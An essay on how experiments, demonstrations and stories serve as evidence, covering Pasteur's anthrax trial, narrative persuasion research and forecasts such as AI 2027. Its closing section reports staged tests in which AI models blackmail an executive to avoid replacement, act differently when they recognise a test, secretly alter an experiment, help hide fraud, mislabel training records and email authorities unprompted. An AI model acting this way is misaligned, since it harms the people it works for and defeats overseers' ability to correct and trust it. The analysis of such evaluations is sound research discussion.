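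The spot appears because every point on the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow. Light waves that pass the edge therefore arrive at the centre in step and reinforce one another. A little to one side, they have travelled different distances and partly cancel out. Arago tried the experiment with a disc about 2 mm wide and saw the spot.

Big Think's *A 200 year old lesson* tells the popular version of this story, in which Poisson ridicules the wave theory and Arago performs "the deciding experiment". Fresnel won the prize in 1819, but the experiment didn't convert his opponents. Biot kept defending the projectile theory of light, and Poisson died in 1840 without accepting the wave theory.

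The philosopher John Worrall argued in 1989 that the spot didn't weigh especially heavily with the judges when they awarded the prize. Their report mentions it only briefly. They seem to have been more impressed by how well Fresnel's formula fitted his measurements of the light and dark fringes beside the shadow of a straight edge, although scientists had known about such fringes since the seventeenth century. The survey *State of the field* cites the philosopher Ronald Giere for the opposing view.

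Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, similarly found little evidence that Dmitri Mendeleev's successful predictions of gallium, scandium and germanium were exceptionally important in winning acceptance for his table of the elements. Chemists gave as much weight to the table's ability to accommodate facts it hadn't predicted, notably the discovery of argon.

The judges could also accept that Fresnel's formula gave the right brightness without accepting that light is a wave. Leconte (2017), in *Predictive success, partial truth and duhemian realism*, notes that Fresnel and Poisson derived the spot in different ways. It is therefore hard to tell which parts of the theory the success supports, just as it is hard to tell which part is wrong when a prediction fails. Still, the spot gave Poisson a reason to take waves more seriously, because he had done the calculation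 himself and his own theory gave him no reason to expect the result.

### Experiments and displays

Arago's test was an experiment, because its result was uncertain. In a demonstration, someone arranges a display for an audience, already expecting it to work. Around 1660, the scientist Robert Boyle pumped the air out of a glass vessel containing a mercury barometer. The mercury fell, and Boyle concluded that air pressure had been holding it up. Once he knew what would happen, he could use the same apparatus for demonstrations.

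In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer describe how Boyle tried to turn what happened in his pump into facts that everyone would accept. He invited reputable witnesses, and for readers who couldn't come he wrote detailed reports that included his failures. The historians call the second method "virtual witnessing".

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes objected that Boyle's air pump leaked and that the Royal Society, where Boyle's colleagues showed it, restricted who could watch. He also thought that people could agree about what they had seen and still disagree about its cause. Boyle's witnesses could confirm that the mercury fell, but not that the vessel was empty. Few people could check for themselves, because pumps were expensive and hard to build. Shapin and Schaffer found that nobody in the 1660s managed to build one from Boyle's written description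 alone.

The sociologist Harry Collins discussed a more spectacular display in a 1988 study, *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel flasks, which many people thought was dangerous. Discover reports that the Board had already dropped and burned flasks in demonstrations without winning the public over. On 17 July 1984, it crashed a train into a flask at 100 miles per hour.

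Millions of people watched on television, according to IFLScience's *On July 17, 1984, Millions of People Tuned In*. They saw the locomotive wrecked and the flask still in one piece, and engineers found that the flask had lost very little pressure. The Board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that anyone not convinced by this wouldn't be convinced by anything.

Collins argued that this was a display rather than an experiment, because the Board's engineers were already confident that the flask would survive. Critics at Greenpeace disputed whether the crash was a severe test, questioning the choice of locomotive and how the Board had prepared the wagon. They argued that hitting something rigid, such as a bridge support, might damage a flask more. A locomotive that crumples absorbs much of the energy of a crash, so the locomotive's destruction may have protected the flask as well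 as making it look strong.

Viewers couldn't see these choices or compare the crash with other possible accidents. Collins says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that scientific work looks more decisive to people further from it. The crash refuted anyone who thought every high-speed collision would burst a flask. Critics who already expected the flask to survive this crash but worried about other accidents had much less reason to change their minds.

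### Pasteur's trial at Pouilly-le-Fort

Anthrax was killing large numbers of sheep in France, and by 1881 the French chemist Louis Pasteur claimed he could protect them by injecting them with weakened anthrax bacteria. One sceptic, a vet named Hippolyte Rossignol, challenged Pasteur to prove it on Rossignol's farm at Pouilly-le-Fort, near Melun. *Experimentation du virus charbonneux* (2002) reports that Pasteur had tried the method on only 14 sheep in his laboratory.

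In *Vaccinating for Anthrax on a Large Scale and Successfully*, Pasteur described his agreement of 28 April with the Agricultural Society of Melun. The Society would supply 60 sheep. Pasteur would vaccinate 25 of them twice, then inject these and 25 unvaccinated sheep with virulent anthrax. He predicted that all the unvaccinated sheep would die and all the vaccinated ones would survive. The other ten would receive no injections and would serve as a comparison to check later whether the vaccinated sheep had returned to normal.

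The Society then replaced two of the sheep with goats and added ten cattle. Pasteur gave the vaccinations on 5 and 17 May. On 31 May, he and his assistants injected the virulent bacteria, alternating between vaccinated and unvaccinated animals to make the comparison fairer.

| Group | Animals | Result on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated, then infected | 24 sheep, 1 goat, 6 cattle | All in good health |
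| Infected without vaccination | 24 sheep, 1 goat, 4 cattle | Goat and all sheep dead by the end of the day; cattle alive, with fever and large swellings |
| No injections | 10 sheep | Kept for comparison |

More than two hundred people came to see the result, according to *The Life Work of Pasteur*. Twenty-one of the unvaccinated sheep were already dead, and the last three died that day. One vaccinated ewe died the next day. In The New York Review of Books, the chemist Max Perutz writes that a post-mortem found she was carrying a fetus that had died about two weeks earlier. The fetus died soon after her second vaccination, so the vaccine may have killed it, though one case can't show this.

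Rossignol and the president of the Society hailed the trial as a great victory. Cassier, in *L'invention et la diffusion du vaccin charbonneux*, quotes Pasteur as saying he couldn't make enough vaccine to meet the demand that followed. This shows that farmers wanted the vaccine, but not that they had all accepted his theory that microbes cause disease.

More than a century later, the historian Gerald Geison compared Pasteur's notebooks with his publications. According to a review of Geison's book *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur*, Pasteur's published accounts suggested that he had weakened the bacteria by exposing them to oxygen in the air. The notebooks show that the vaccine used at Pouilly-le-Fort came from a different method, which used the antiseptic potassium bichromate. The recollections of Pasteur's laboratory technician also support Geison, according to a letter to The New York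 Review of Books.

Pasteur had a rival, the vet Jean-Joseph Henri Toussaint, who in August 1880 had protected 22 of 26 sheep with a vaccine treated with another antiseptic, carbolic acid. According to *Louis Pasteur*, a review of Pasteur's career, he forbade his assistants to publish their own antiseptic method until they had found a way to weaken the bacteria with oxygen.

The difference also mattered to the dispute about what causes anthrax. In January 1881, *Experiments Regarding Anthrax* said that Toussaint's results counted against the bacterial theory, because his vaccine worked even though the acid had destroyed the bacteria. A reader who accepted this argument might have interpreted the Pouilly-le-Fort trial differently if he had known that Pasteur had also used an antiseptic.

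### What the audience was entitled to believe

The people at Pouilly-le-Fort had good reason to believe that Pasteur's injections had protected the vaccinated animals. If the vaccine did nothing and someone had divided the 50 sheep and goats at random, the chance that all 25 deaths by 2 June would fall in the unvaccinated group would be about 1 in 126 trillion. The agreement didn't require random assignment, but no ordinary difference between the groups could plausibly explain this result.

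They had much less reason to believe anything about how Pasteur had made the vaccine, because they had only his word for what was in the syringe. In his defence, Perutz points out that Pasteur never said he had used air. Perutz adds that bichromate also oxidises the bacteria, and that the bacteria were still alive, since one of Pasteur's assistants had passed them through mice after treating them. If so, Gavi's *Scrutiny or public spectacle* is wrong to describe the vaccine as killed, and the trial challenged Pasteur's theory less than Toussaint's results had seemed to.

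Perutz's defence doesn't fully answer Geison's charge of deception, because people can mislead an audience without saying anything false. Perutz says that Pasteur went on to develop his air-treated vaccine and that farmers were soon using it, but the trial had tested a different one. Although the later vaccine worked well, a farmer who relied on the trial in June 1881 couldn't have known that it would.

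### When a display gives opponents a reason

Despite this deception, the trial gave sceptical vets a reason, by standards they already held, to change their minds about vaccination. This was partly because Pasteur had put his prediction in writing five weeks before the result. If five vaccinated sheep had died, he couldn't have said that he had only expected most of them to live. He was more cautious about cattle, predicting that the unvaccinated ones would die or at least become very ill, so their swellings and fever were a less impressive success. Fixing a prediction in advance doesn't remove Duhem's problem, but people who have agreed on the terms of a test find it harder to blame those terms afterwards.

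The vets could also see what happened without the vaccine. If Pasteur had infected only vaccinated sheep, a critic could have said the bacteria were too weak to kill. The Generating Board had no such comparison. If it had also crashed a train into a container that everyone considered unsafe, and the container had burst, viewers would have had a better idea of how severe the test was.

The trial was more convincing because Rossignol was a sceptic and it took place on his farm. He had reason to look for mistakes, and his praise for Pasteur counted for more than praise from Pasteur's friends. But hostile witnesses can be unfair. Duhem warned that vanity makes physicists too indulgent towards their own systems and too severe towards other people's. Hostile witnesses can also check only what they have access to, which at Pouilly-le-Fort didn't include how Pasteur had made the vaccine.

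Other people must therefore be able to repeat the result. When vets in Turin tried Pasteur's vaccine, it failed to protect their sheep. Pasteur said that they had tested it with blood from an animal dead for more than a day, and so had injected other germs as well. The Turin vets published a reply accusing him of dogmatism. This was Duhem's problem again, since the two sides disagreed about whether the test or the vaccine was at fault. The German bacteriologist Robert Koch complained in 1882 that Pasteur had described his methods too vaguely for anyone else to repeat or examine them.

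Even repeated experiments don't always end a dispute. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) studies the American physicist Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and didn't find the waves, but they couldn't rule out their own lack of skill as the reason. To know whether a detector worked, they needed to know whether there were waves for it to detect. Vets testing a vaccine have an advantage here, because they can check that an injection is deadly by seeing whether it kills unvaccinated sheep. Most physicists had rejected Weber's claim by about 1975, but he and his supporters never did.

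Farmers eventually repeated Pasteur's success on a huge scale, but there were disasters. In 1887, a vaccination near Odessa killed 3,549 sheep, about 80 per cent of those vaccinated. But Perutz reports that by 1894 people had vaccinated 3.4 million sheep, of which about 1 per cent died of anthrax, compared with 9 per cent of unvaccinated sheep. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* (Goossens, 2024) quotes a 1914 count of more than 41 million doses. Farmers who vaccinated may have looked after their sheep better, so the vaccine may not explain the whole difference in deaths. But a farmer who vaccinated half his flock could compare the two halves himself, whatever he thought of Pasteur or germs.

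## Whether stories can be evidence for someone with another worldview

A novel about an anthrax outbreak may change a reader's mind about vaccines, even though he can't check the results by counting sheep, as Pasteur's farmers could. People with different frameworks will often listen to each other's stories even when they reject each other's arguments, because they can follow a plot without agreeing with it. Psychologists have measured how much stories change beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether the people whose beliefs change have learned anything.

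### How stories are supposed to change beliefs

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that stories persuade by absorbing the reader. They called this absorption "transportation" and described it as a merging of attention, imagery and feeling, focused on the events of the story. A transported reader may not notice someone entering the room, and may temporarily lose touch with facts that contradict the story.

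Green and Brock suggested three ways this could change her beliefs. She is less likely to argue with the story. She also imagines the events so vividly that they may affect her somewhat as her own experiences do. And she becomes attached to the characters, which gives their beliefs and experiences more influence over hers. In a later review, Green and Appel (2024) also discuss reduced resistance to persuasion as a possible result of transportation.

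If a reader believes a story only because she has stopped arguing with it, she would have believed a false one just as easily. The other two mechanisms are harder to judge, because imagining an illness vividly may teach her something about being ill, and liking a character may lead her to take seriously a view she would otherwise dismiss.

### Murder at the mall

In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. The story came from a doctor's book about dying and described a real murder, but the researchers told some of the students that it was fiction. The students then answered questions about violence, psychiatric patients and whether the world is just, and rated how absorbed they had been in the story.

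The half of the students who were more transported thought stabbings were more common, scoring 11.35 on a two-question index, compared with 10.26 for the other half. Whether the students thought the story was fact or fiction made little difference. In the third experiment, the researchers told some of the 274 students that the story was a doctor's dream. These students were about as transported as the rest and gave similar answers, even though a dream isn't evidence of how often people are stabbed in Ohio.

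Many students had forgotten the label by the time the researchers asked about it. The first three experiments also had no group that read nothing, so they can't show that the story raised anyone's estimate. People who already feared violence might have found the story more absorbing. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs weeks earlier, and found that those beliefs didn't predict how transported the students were.

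In the second experiment, 69 students circled "Pinocchios", meaning anything in the story that seemed false. The less transported students circled about ten on average and the more transported ones about four. This fits the idea that transported readers stop arguing with the story, but some students may have been less absorbed because they had noticed more flaws.

Only the fourth experiment succeeded in changing how transported people were. In its story, a boy and his dog are stranded on an iceberg without food, and neither harms the other before a pilot rescues them. Some students read it normally, while others looked for words that a ten-year-old wouldn't understand. The second group was less transported and agreed less with statements about loyalty, averaging 4.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.86 for the normal readers and 4.50 for students who hadn't read the story. The second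 group also remembered the story slightly less well, and the difference in beliefs between the two reading groups was no longer clear after Green and Brock adjusted for this.

### How large the effects are

Across 76 later articles that measured transportation, or how absorbed people were in a story, more absorbed people tended to hold beliefs that fit the story (average correlation 0.26). They also tended to have attitudes (0.44) and intentions (0.31) that fit it, and fewer critical thoughts (−0.20). These correlations mostly compare more absorbed people with less absorbed ones, so they don't show how much a story changes the average person.

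To find out whether stories persuade people, researchers have to compare people who received a story with people who didn't. Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined such studies in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*. They found correlations of 0.17 between receiving a story and holding beliefs that fit it, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though the behaviour figure comes from only five studies. If the two groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.17 means that their average beliefs differ by about a third of a standard deviation.

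*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on films, television and radio from 2009 to 2020. Its main analysis covered 63 comparisons between people who received a story and people who received no message or an unrelated one.

| Experiments | Average effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
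| In a laboratory | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| Online | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.57 |
| In the field | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |

An effect of 0.24 is modest. If views follow a bell curve, a random person who received the story would hold a view closer to it than a random person from the comparison group about 57 per cent of the time. The field experiments matter most for ordinary life, but their average effect is too uncertain to rule out zero. Effects measured more than a day later averaged 0.20, which suggests that some last, but effects usually shrank over time in studies that measured them more than once.

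Other kinds of message may work nearly as well as stories. Rahmani and colleagues detected no reliable difference across 14 comparisons between a story and a non-story message with the same content. They suggest the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. In another set of 14 studies, stories changed attitudes and intentions more than other messages did, but not beliefs.

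Reviews of particular subjects also give mixed results. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* found a correlation of only 0.063 across 25 studies, and no significant effect for printed stories. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* found that statistics were more closely linked to beliefs and attitudes, and stories to intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025) found that stories made people see more risk and intend to do more about it. A story may therefore get someone to act on a danger without giving them a more accurate idea of how likely it is.

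Averages can also hide differences between audiences. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* reports that the same story produced different patterns of transportation and counterarguing in three groups. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man attending his college fraternity's reunion. Those who already knew about fraternities or were close to someone gay were more transported. People who had agreed to donate their organs were also more absorbed by television plots about organ donation than people who hadn't. If this is typical, stories work least well on people whose framework is furthest from the storyteller's.

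### Exchanging stories on the doorstep

A voter talking with a canvasser can question the person telling the story and tell their own. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, studied such conversations in three field experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States.

The first experiment was about unauthorized immigrants. The researchers recruited voters for what looked like an unrelated series of surveys and randomly assigned 7,870 of them to one of three kinds of visit. In the full version, canvassers told voters about immigrants they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. They also asked each voter about a time when they had really needed compassion and someone had shown it, and avoided judging anything the voter said. Then they addressed common misconceptions and explained why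 they supported immigrants. The short version left out only the stories. The third group had a one-minute chat about something else.

Canvassers reached 2,374 of these voters. On average across the follow-up surveys, the full version made voters' attitudes more favourable by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect was still detectable about four and a half months after the visit. The short version had no detectable effect (0.02), and the difference between the two versions was unlikely to be due to chance. Voters in the full-version group strongly supported 33 per cent of the pro-immigrant policies in the survey, compared with 29 per cent in the group that talked about something else. These averages include people who ended the conversation almost at once. Among those who got as far as giving their view, the estimated effect was 0.12 standard deviations.

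The short version's failure shows only that these arguments didn't work in conversations that averaged five minutes, not that arguments never work. The full version averaged eleven minutes. Kalla and Broockman doubt that the extra time explains the difference in results, because longer conversations weren't more effective in their second experiment. But a voter in the full version heard stories, told one and had a sympathetic listener, and the experiment can't show how much each mattered.

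The other two experiments were about transgender people. In one, voters who only watched other people's stories on video changed as much (0.08) as voters who also exchanged stories with the canvasser. In the other, exchanging stories by telephone had half that effect (0.04). An earlier study of 501 voters in South Florida had found an effect of 0.16. Kalla and Broockman (2023) later tested separately the strategies that these conversations had combined, in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* Their results supported "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone from the other group.

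Whether these voters changed their minds for good reasons depends on how the stories affected them. Someone who remembers being helped when he was desperate may realise that he already thinks desperate people deserve help but had never applied this to immigrants. He has then found a reason within his own framework, much as the king might if Moore asked him what his father had stood on. But canvassers for the other side could tell true stories about people robbed by unauthorized immigrants, and ask voters about a time when they felt unsafe. Voters would not learn from either set of stories how often immigrants commit crimes or what a policy would cost.

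### What a story can be evidence of

One true story is enough to refute the claim that something never happens. If a man thinks no intelligent person would ever join a cult, he has to give this up once he hears from an engineer who did, provided he believes her. A fictional engineer can't refute him, because novelists can write about things that never happen. But a novel could describe a lonely woman who ends up in a cult by accepting one invitation after another, and he might recognise each step as something people do. He would then have a reason to take seriously a possibility he had overlooked.

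Stories can also give people some idea of what a situation is like. If L. A. Paul is right about transformative experiences, a story about childbirth or religious faith can't replace having the experience. It can still correct a mistake, such as the idea that believers never feel doubt. Readers can check this sort of story by asking several people who have been in the situation whether it matches their experience.

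A story can also suggest how causes connect. Suppose Moore tells the king about a prince whose courtiers taught him that the world began with him. Anyone who agreed was promoted and anyone who laughed was sent away, so after twenty years everybody the prince met believed the doctrine or pretended to. The story explains how a whole court could agree on something false, and the king can find out who gets promoted at his own. It doesn't show that his courtiers are unreliable, much less that the earth is old. The courtiers may reply with a story about a clever foreigner who cheats an honest king, and he should test that one as well.

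Stories are poor evidence of how often something happens, because writers choose them for other reasons. A writer who wants a true story about a stabbing at a mall might search a whole country for one. If the country averages five a year, and they happen independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is over 99 per cent. If it averages fifty, the chance is almost exactly 100 per cent. She will find her story either way, so it hardly helps a reader decide whether the average is five or fifty.

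The story would be better evidence of how common stabbings are if the reader had picked one of the country's 1,000 malls in advance and a stabbing had then happened there. The chance of that is about 0.5 per cent if there are five stabbings a year and about 5 per cent if there are fifty, so the stabbing would favour the higher figure by about ten to one. Likewise, a researcher who interviews every tenth patient at a hospital can learn about frequency from their stories. Green and Brock's students read about one murder, which an author had chosen for its effect, so it shouldn't have changed their estimates much, however absorbed they were.

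### Camp and Fraser on learning a perspective

The American philosopher Elisabeth Camp thinks stories can teach people more than separate facts. In *Perspectives in Imaginative Engagement with Fiction* (2017), she describes a perspective as an open-ended disposition to notice some things more than others, and to explain and respond to them in certain ways. Two people can agree on every fact about a colleague and still differ in perspective, because one sees his rudeness as central to who he is and the other sees it as a result of his shyness.

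Camp holds that trying on a perspective means letting it organise one's thoughts, not just supposing that certain statements are true. A good story can help someone do this, and afterwards she may keep noticing things she used to overlook. Stories can therefore partly meet the demand that people learn a rival framework from inside, without requiring them to live in it for years.

The philosopher Rachel Fraser applies a similar idea to true stories in *Narrative Testimony* (2021). Philosophers who write about learning from other people usually discuss single statements, such as "The train leaves at six". Fraser argues that people who listen to a story depend on the speaker for much more, including a sense of which events matter and how they fit together.

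For example, a woman might tell a colleague about a year of small incidents at work, in which managers interrupted her, joked about her and credited her ideas to other people. He may have seen most of these incidents and thought nothing of them. Her story connects them, and he can adopt her view of the office as well as learn the facts. If he then counts interruptions at the next ten meetings and finds that managers interrupt women twice as often as men, her perspective has helped him discover something he would have missed from his own.

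But he depends on her just as much if she is wrong. A conspiracy theorist also connects small incidents, and his listeners start noticing suspicious coincidences everywhere. They may feel they finally understand what is going on. Someone who adopts a perspective therefore needs to test it on cases the storyteller didn't choose and count those that don't fit. The ten meetings are a fair test because nobody picked them for what would happen in them.

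### Currie's doubts about fiction

In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), the philosopher Gregory Currie accepts that people sometimes learn from novels and films, but doubts that they learn much or do so reliably. A novelist can succeed with readers and critics without getting human psychology right. Novelists also have nothing like the institutions scientists use to find each other's mistakes. Readers often feel that they have gained an insight, but the feeling doesn't show that they have.

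Currie also considers the comparison between fiction and thought experiments, which scientists and philosophers use to test ideas. A thought experiment is usually short, and people can change one detail to see whether the conclusion still follows. Galileo, for instance, imagined a heavy stone tied to a light one. If heavy stones fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the two together are heavier than either, so they should fall faster still. Anyone can check this reasoning for mistakes. In a long novel, the style and detail that make a character convincing also make it harder to separate what the author has shown from what she has made attractive.

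Green and Brock's results support Currie, because their readers responded in much the same way to a supposed news report, a short story and a dream. Currie's objection is weaker when readers can check what they have learned. Someone who reads a novel about nursing may come to think that night shifts are lonelier than day shifts, and can then get evidence by asking nurses. The objection doesn't defeat Camp's account if a perspective is a guide to where to look, but Currie is right that a reader who never looks has little reason to trust it.

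### A story with dates in it

Most stories contain no predictions that anyone could check. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is an exception. It describes, mostly month by month, how an imaginary American company called OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027, the company has a system that writes software better than the best human programmers. Later systems pursue goals that their makers didn't intend. In one of the story's two endings, people slow down and regain control. In the other, the AI systems eventually kill almost everyone.

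The story lets a reader follow a chain of causes that might sound absurd in summary. Each event provides a motive or means for the next, so someone who has never understood why anyone would fear AI can see how a person with that fear thinks. Camp describes this kind of help. Currie's worry also applies, since readers may find the later chapters believable partly because the earlier ones were so detailed.

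The detail also makes the whole story less likely. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A reader who finds every step plausible may find the ending plausible too. The story's authors didn't claim that events would follow it exactly, and some of them expected the most powerful systems to arrive later than they do in the story.

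*AI 2027* included figures that could turn out wrong. It forecast that AI systems would solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults, by mid-2025. The best published scores that summer were about 75 per cent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), by the same authors, compared many such forecasts with what had happened. It estimated very roughly that progress on the measurable quantities had been 65 per cent as fast as in the story, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

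If progress continued at that rate, the 23 months between publication and OpenBrain's superhuman programmer would become about 35, moving the event from March 2027 to about March 2028. This correction is useful, and it was possible only because the forecast gave dates and numbers. But the forecasters graded themselves, without sceptical witnesses like those at Pouilly-le-Fort. The lack of such witnesses matters more when judging whether a general description of the AI industry has come true than when checking a test score.

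The grades give readers some reason to trust the authors' judgment about how fast AI is improving, but how much depends on what other people expected. If someone who accepted the story's account of AI gave a prediction a 70 per cent chance and a sceptic gave it 60 per cent, the prediction coming true favours the first person's view by only 70 to 60. If the sceptic had given it 10 per cent, it would favour that view by seven to one.

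The results of the 2025 predictions are much weaker evidence about the later chapters. Someone who thinks that AI will improve quickly, but that companies will notice and correct any dangerous behaviour, would have expected most of the same results in 2025, so the predictions' success gives her little reason to change her mind about the endings. A slower pace doesn't refute the endings either, since the same events could happen a few years later. To test the later chapters, she and the authors would have to find something they disagree about that should happen well before either ending, such as whether a company will keep using a system after finding that it has deceived its engineers. They would then have to write down their predictions before anyone knows the answer.

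## What staged demonstrations of AI misbehavior are evidence of

The AI systems in *AI 2027* are fictional, but researchers can also put a real AI system into an invented situation and record what it does. In a staged demonstration, they build or search for a scenario in which the system misbehaves. Because the researchers chose the scenario, people can agree about what the system did and still disagree about what it would do in other situations.

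### The blackmail scenario

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 AI models from several developers. Each model played an assistant called Alex, which could read all the email at an invented company and send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. Alex then found emails saying that the company was moving away from this goal, and that an executive called Kyle Johnson would replace Alex that day with a model that shared the company's new aims. Other emails revealed that Johnson was having an affair.

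Nobody told the models to blackmail Johnson, but 15 of the 16 did in at least some of their 100 runs. In a second version, the models had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same aims as Alex. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of nine models used blackmail.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 |
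| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 |

When Anthropic removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. This is good evidence that those two features caused the blackmail. A short list of prohibitions, including an explicit one against using people's private affairs as leverage, cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

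The rates measure fairly precisely how Opus 4 responds to one scenario, which was run 100 times, but not how many other scenarios would have the same effect. Anthropic also gave several reasons not to expect such rates in ordinary use. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that his superiors were out of reach, which left few harmless ways to stop him. They also put the affair close to the planned shutdown, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a striking detail because stories normally include such details for a reason. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. At the time, they knew of no such case in real use.

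Models may also behave differently when they can tell that a situation is a test. In 500 runs of the scenario, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It wrote that the situation was real in 21.4 per cent of runs, and it used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of those. When it wrote that it was in a test, it used blackmail in 6.5 per cent of runs. The main results might therefore understate what models would do in a more convincing scenario. But what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

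### Later models and new scenarios

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has resorted to blackmail in this test. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that earlier models had learned the behavior from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic then trained its models on stories in which AI characters in similar situations behave well and explain why.

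The perfect scores are hard to interpret. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld the full results of these tests. The model so often wrote that it was being tested that Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency. Researchers later took Claude Sonnet 4.5, another model with a perfect score, and suppressed the internal activity that represents being tested. Its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. This suggests that the new training accounts for much of the improvement, though some of it may depend on the model recognising the test.

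The 7 per cent figure comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which also describes four new kinds of failure. In invented scenarios, models secretly altered an experiment they had objected to, helped a company founder hide a payment from investors, falsely labelled records that would be used in training, and coached an employee to reveal a misleading safety claim. Another AI model ran the scenarios and played the people in them. The researchers ran every scenario except the one about false labels 20 times per model.

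The models differed greatly. Of the 12 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs, one other did so once, and the remaining ten never did. In the fraud scenario, DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In the scenario about the safety claim, the researchers had no reliable automatic way to count coaching, so they counted how often a model itself sent confidential information outside the company. This was rare, and no model did it in more than three runs.

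Twenty runs can show that these models differ, but not that any of them is safe. A model that misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs would still have about a 12 per cent chance of not misbehaving in any of 20. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they were searching for interesting failures and often fitted the details to the models they were working with. A model with a low score might misbehave just as often as the others in a version fitted to it.

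### Two inferences from a staged demonstration

One could infer that the model will misbehave in similar situations in real use. This can be a serious worry even if such situations are rare. Suppose a model handles 100 million tasks a year, and one in a million resembles the staged scenario closely enough that the model misbehaves half the time. We would expect about 50 incidents a year. If only one task in 100 billion is that similar, there would probably be none. The demonstration doesn't show how common such tasks are.

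The other inference is that the developers' training has a flaw, which may cause trouble in quite different situations or in later models trained the same way. This inference can hold even if nobody ever meets an executive like Johnson, as long as the misbehaviour comes from something the model carries into other situations, not just from a peculiarity of the prompt. Both inferences get weaker as the scenario gets odder.

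The oddness of a staged scenario can strongly affect a model's behaviour. In another staged scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the FBI or journalists when its task was to keep audit logs of a company's internal documents. A researcher later made the scenario less odd by giving the model one general tool instead of two and removing a sentence that told it to decide when and how to use its tools. The whistleblowing disappeared, although the documents gave the model just as much reason to report the company. The test may have missed some cases because the researcher turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning and cut conversations short, but it still suggests that whistleblowing is very unlikely in ordinary use.

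The same researcher checked whether Claude models would follow any sufficiently strong hint. A document mentioned a security flaw that would let the models start mass-producing paperclips, but they almost never used it. The prompt alone therefore doesn't explain the whistleblowing, and the models' own dispositions must have contributed. This weakly supports the inference about training, even though the inference about real use fails.

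The blackmail scenario has withstood criticism somewhat better. A critic who found it bizarre rewrote it as an ordinary change from one supplier's model to another's. Opus 4 used blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but in about half it still tried to prevent the change, for example by leaking news of the affair or inventing technical problems. The critic then changed an instruction that told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and got very different results. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on wording. It could still be harmful, because a similar instruction could easily appear in real use.

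### How searching weakens the evidence

A writer who searches a whole country for a stabbing at a mall will find one whether such stabbings are common or rare. Researchers who search for misbehaviour in AI models face a similar problem. Suppose every model is either bad, and misbehaves in 1 scenario in 100, or good, and misbehaves in 1 in 1,000. Misbehaviour in a single scenario picked at random is then ten times as likely with a bad model as with a good one.

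Now suppose researchers try 200 scenarios and publish one in which the model misbehaved, without saying what happened in the rest. Readers learn only that the model misbehaved at least once. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 86.6 per cent, for a bad model and 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18.1 per cent, for a good one.

| Scenarios tried | Chance of success with a bad model | Chance of success with a good model | Strength of evidence for "bad" |
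|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 to 1 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 86.5% | 1.2 to 1 |

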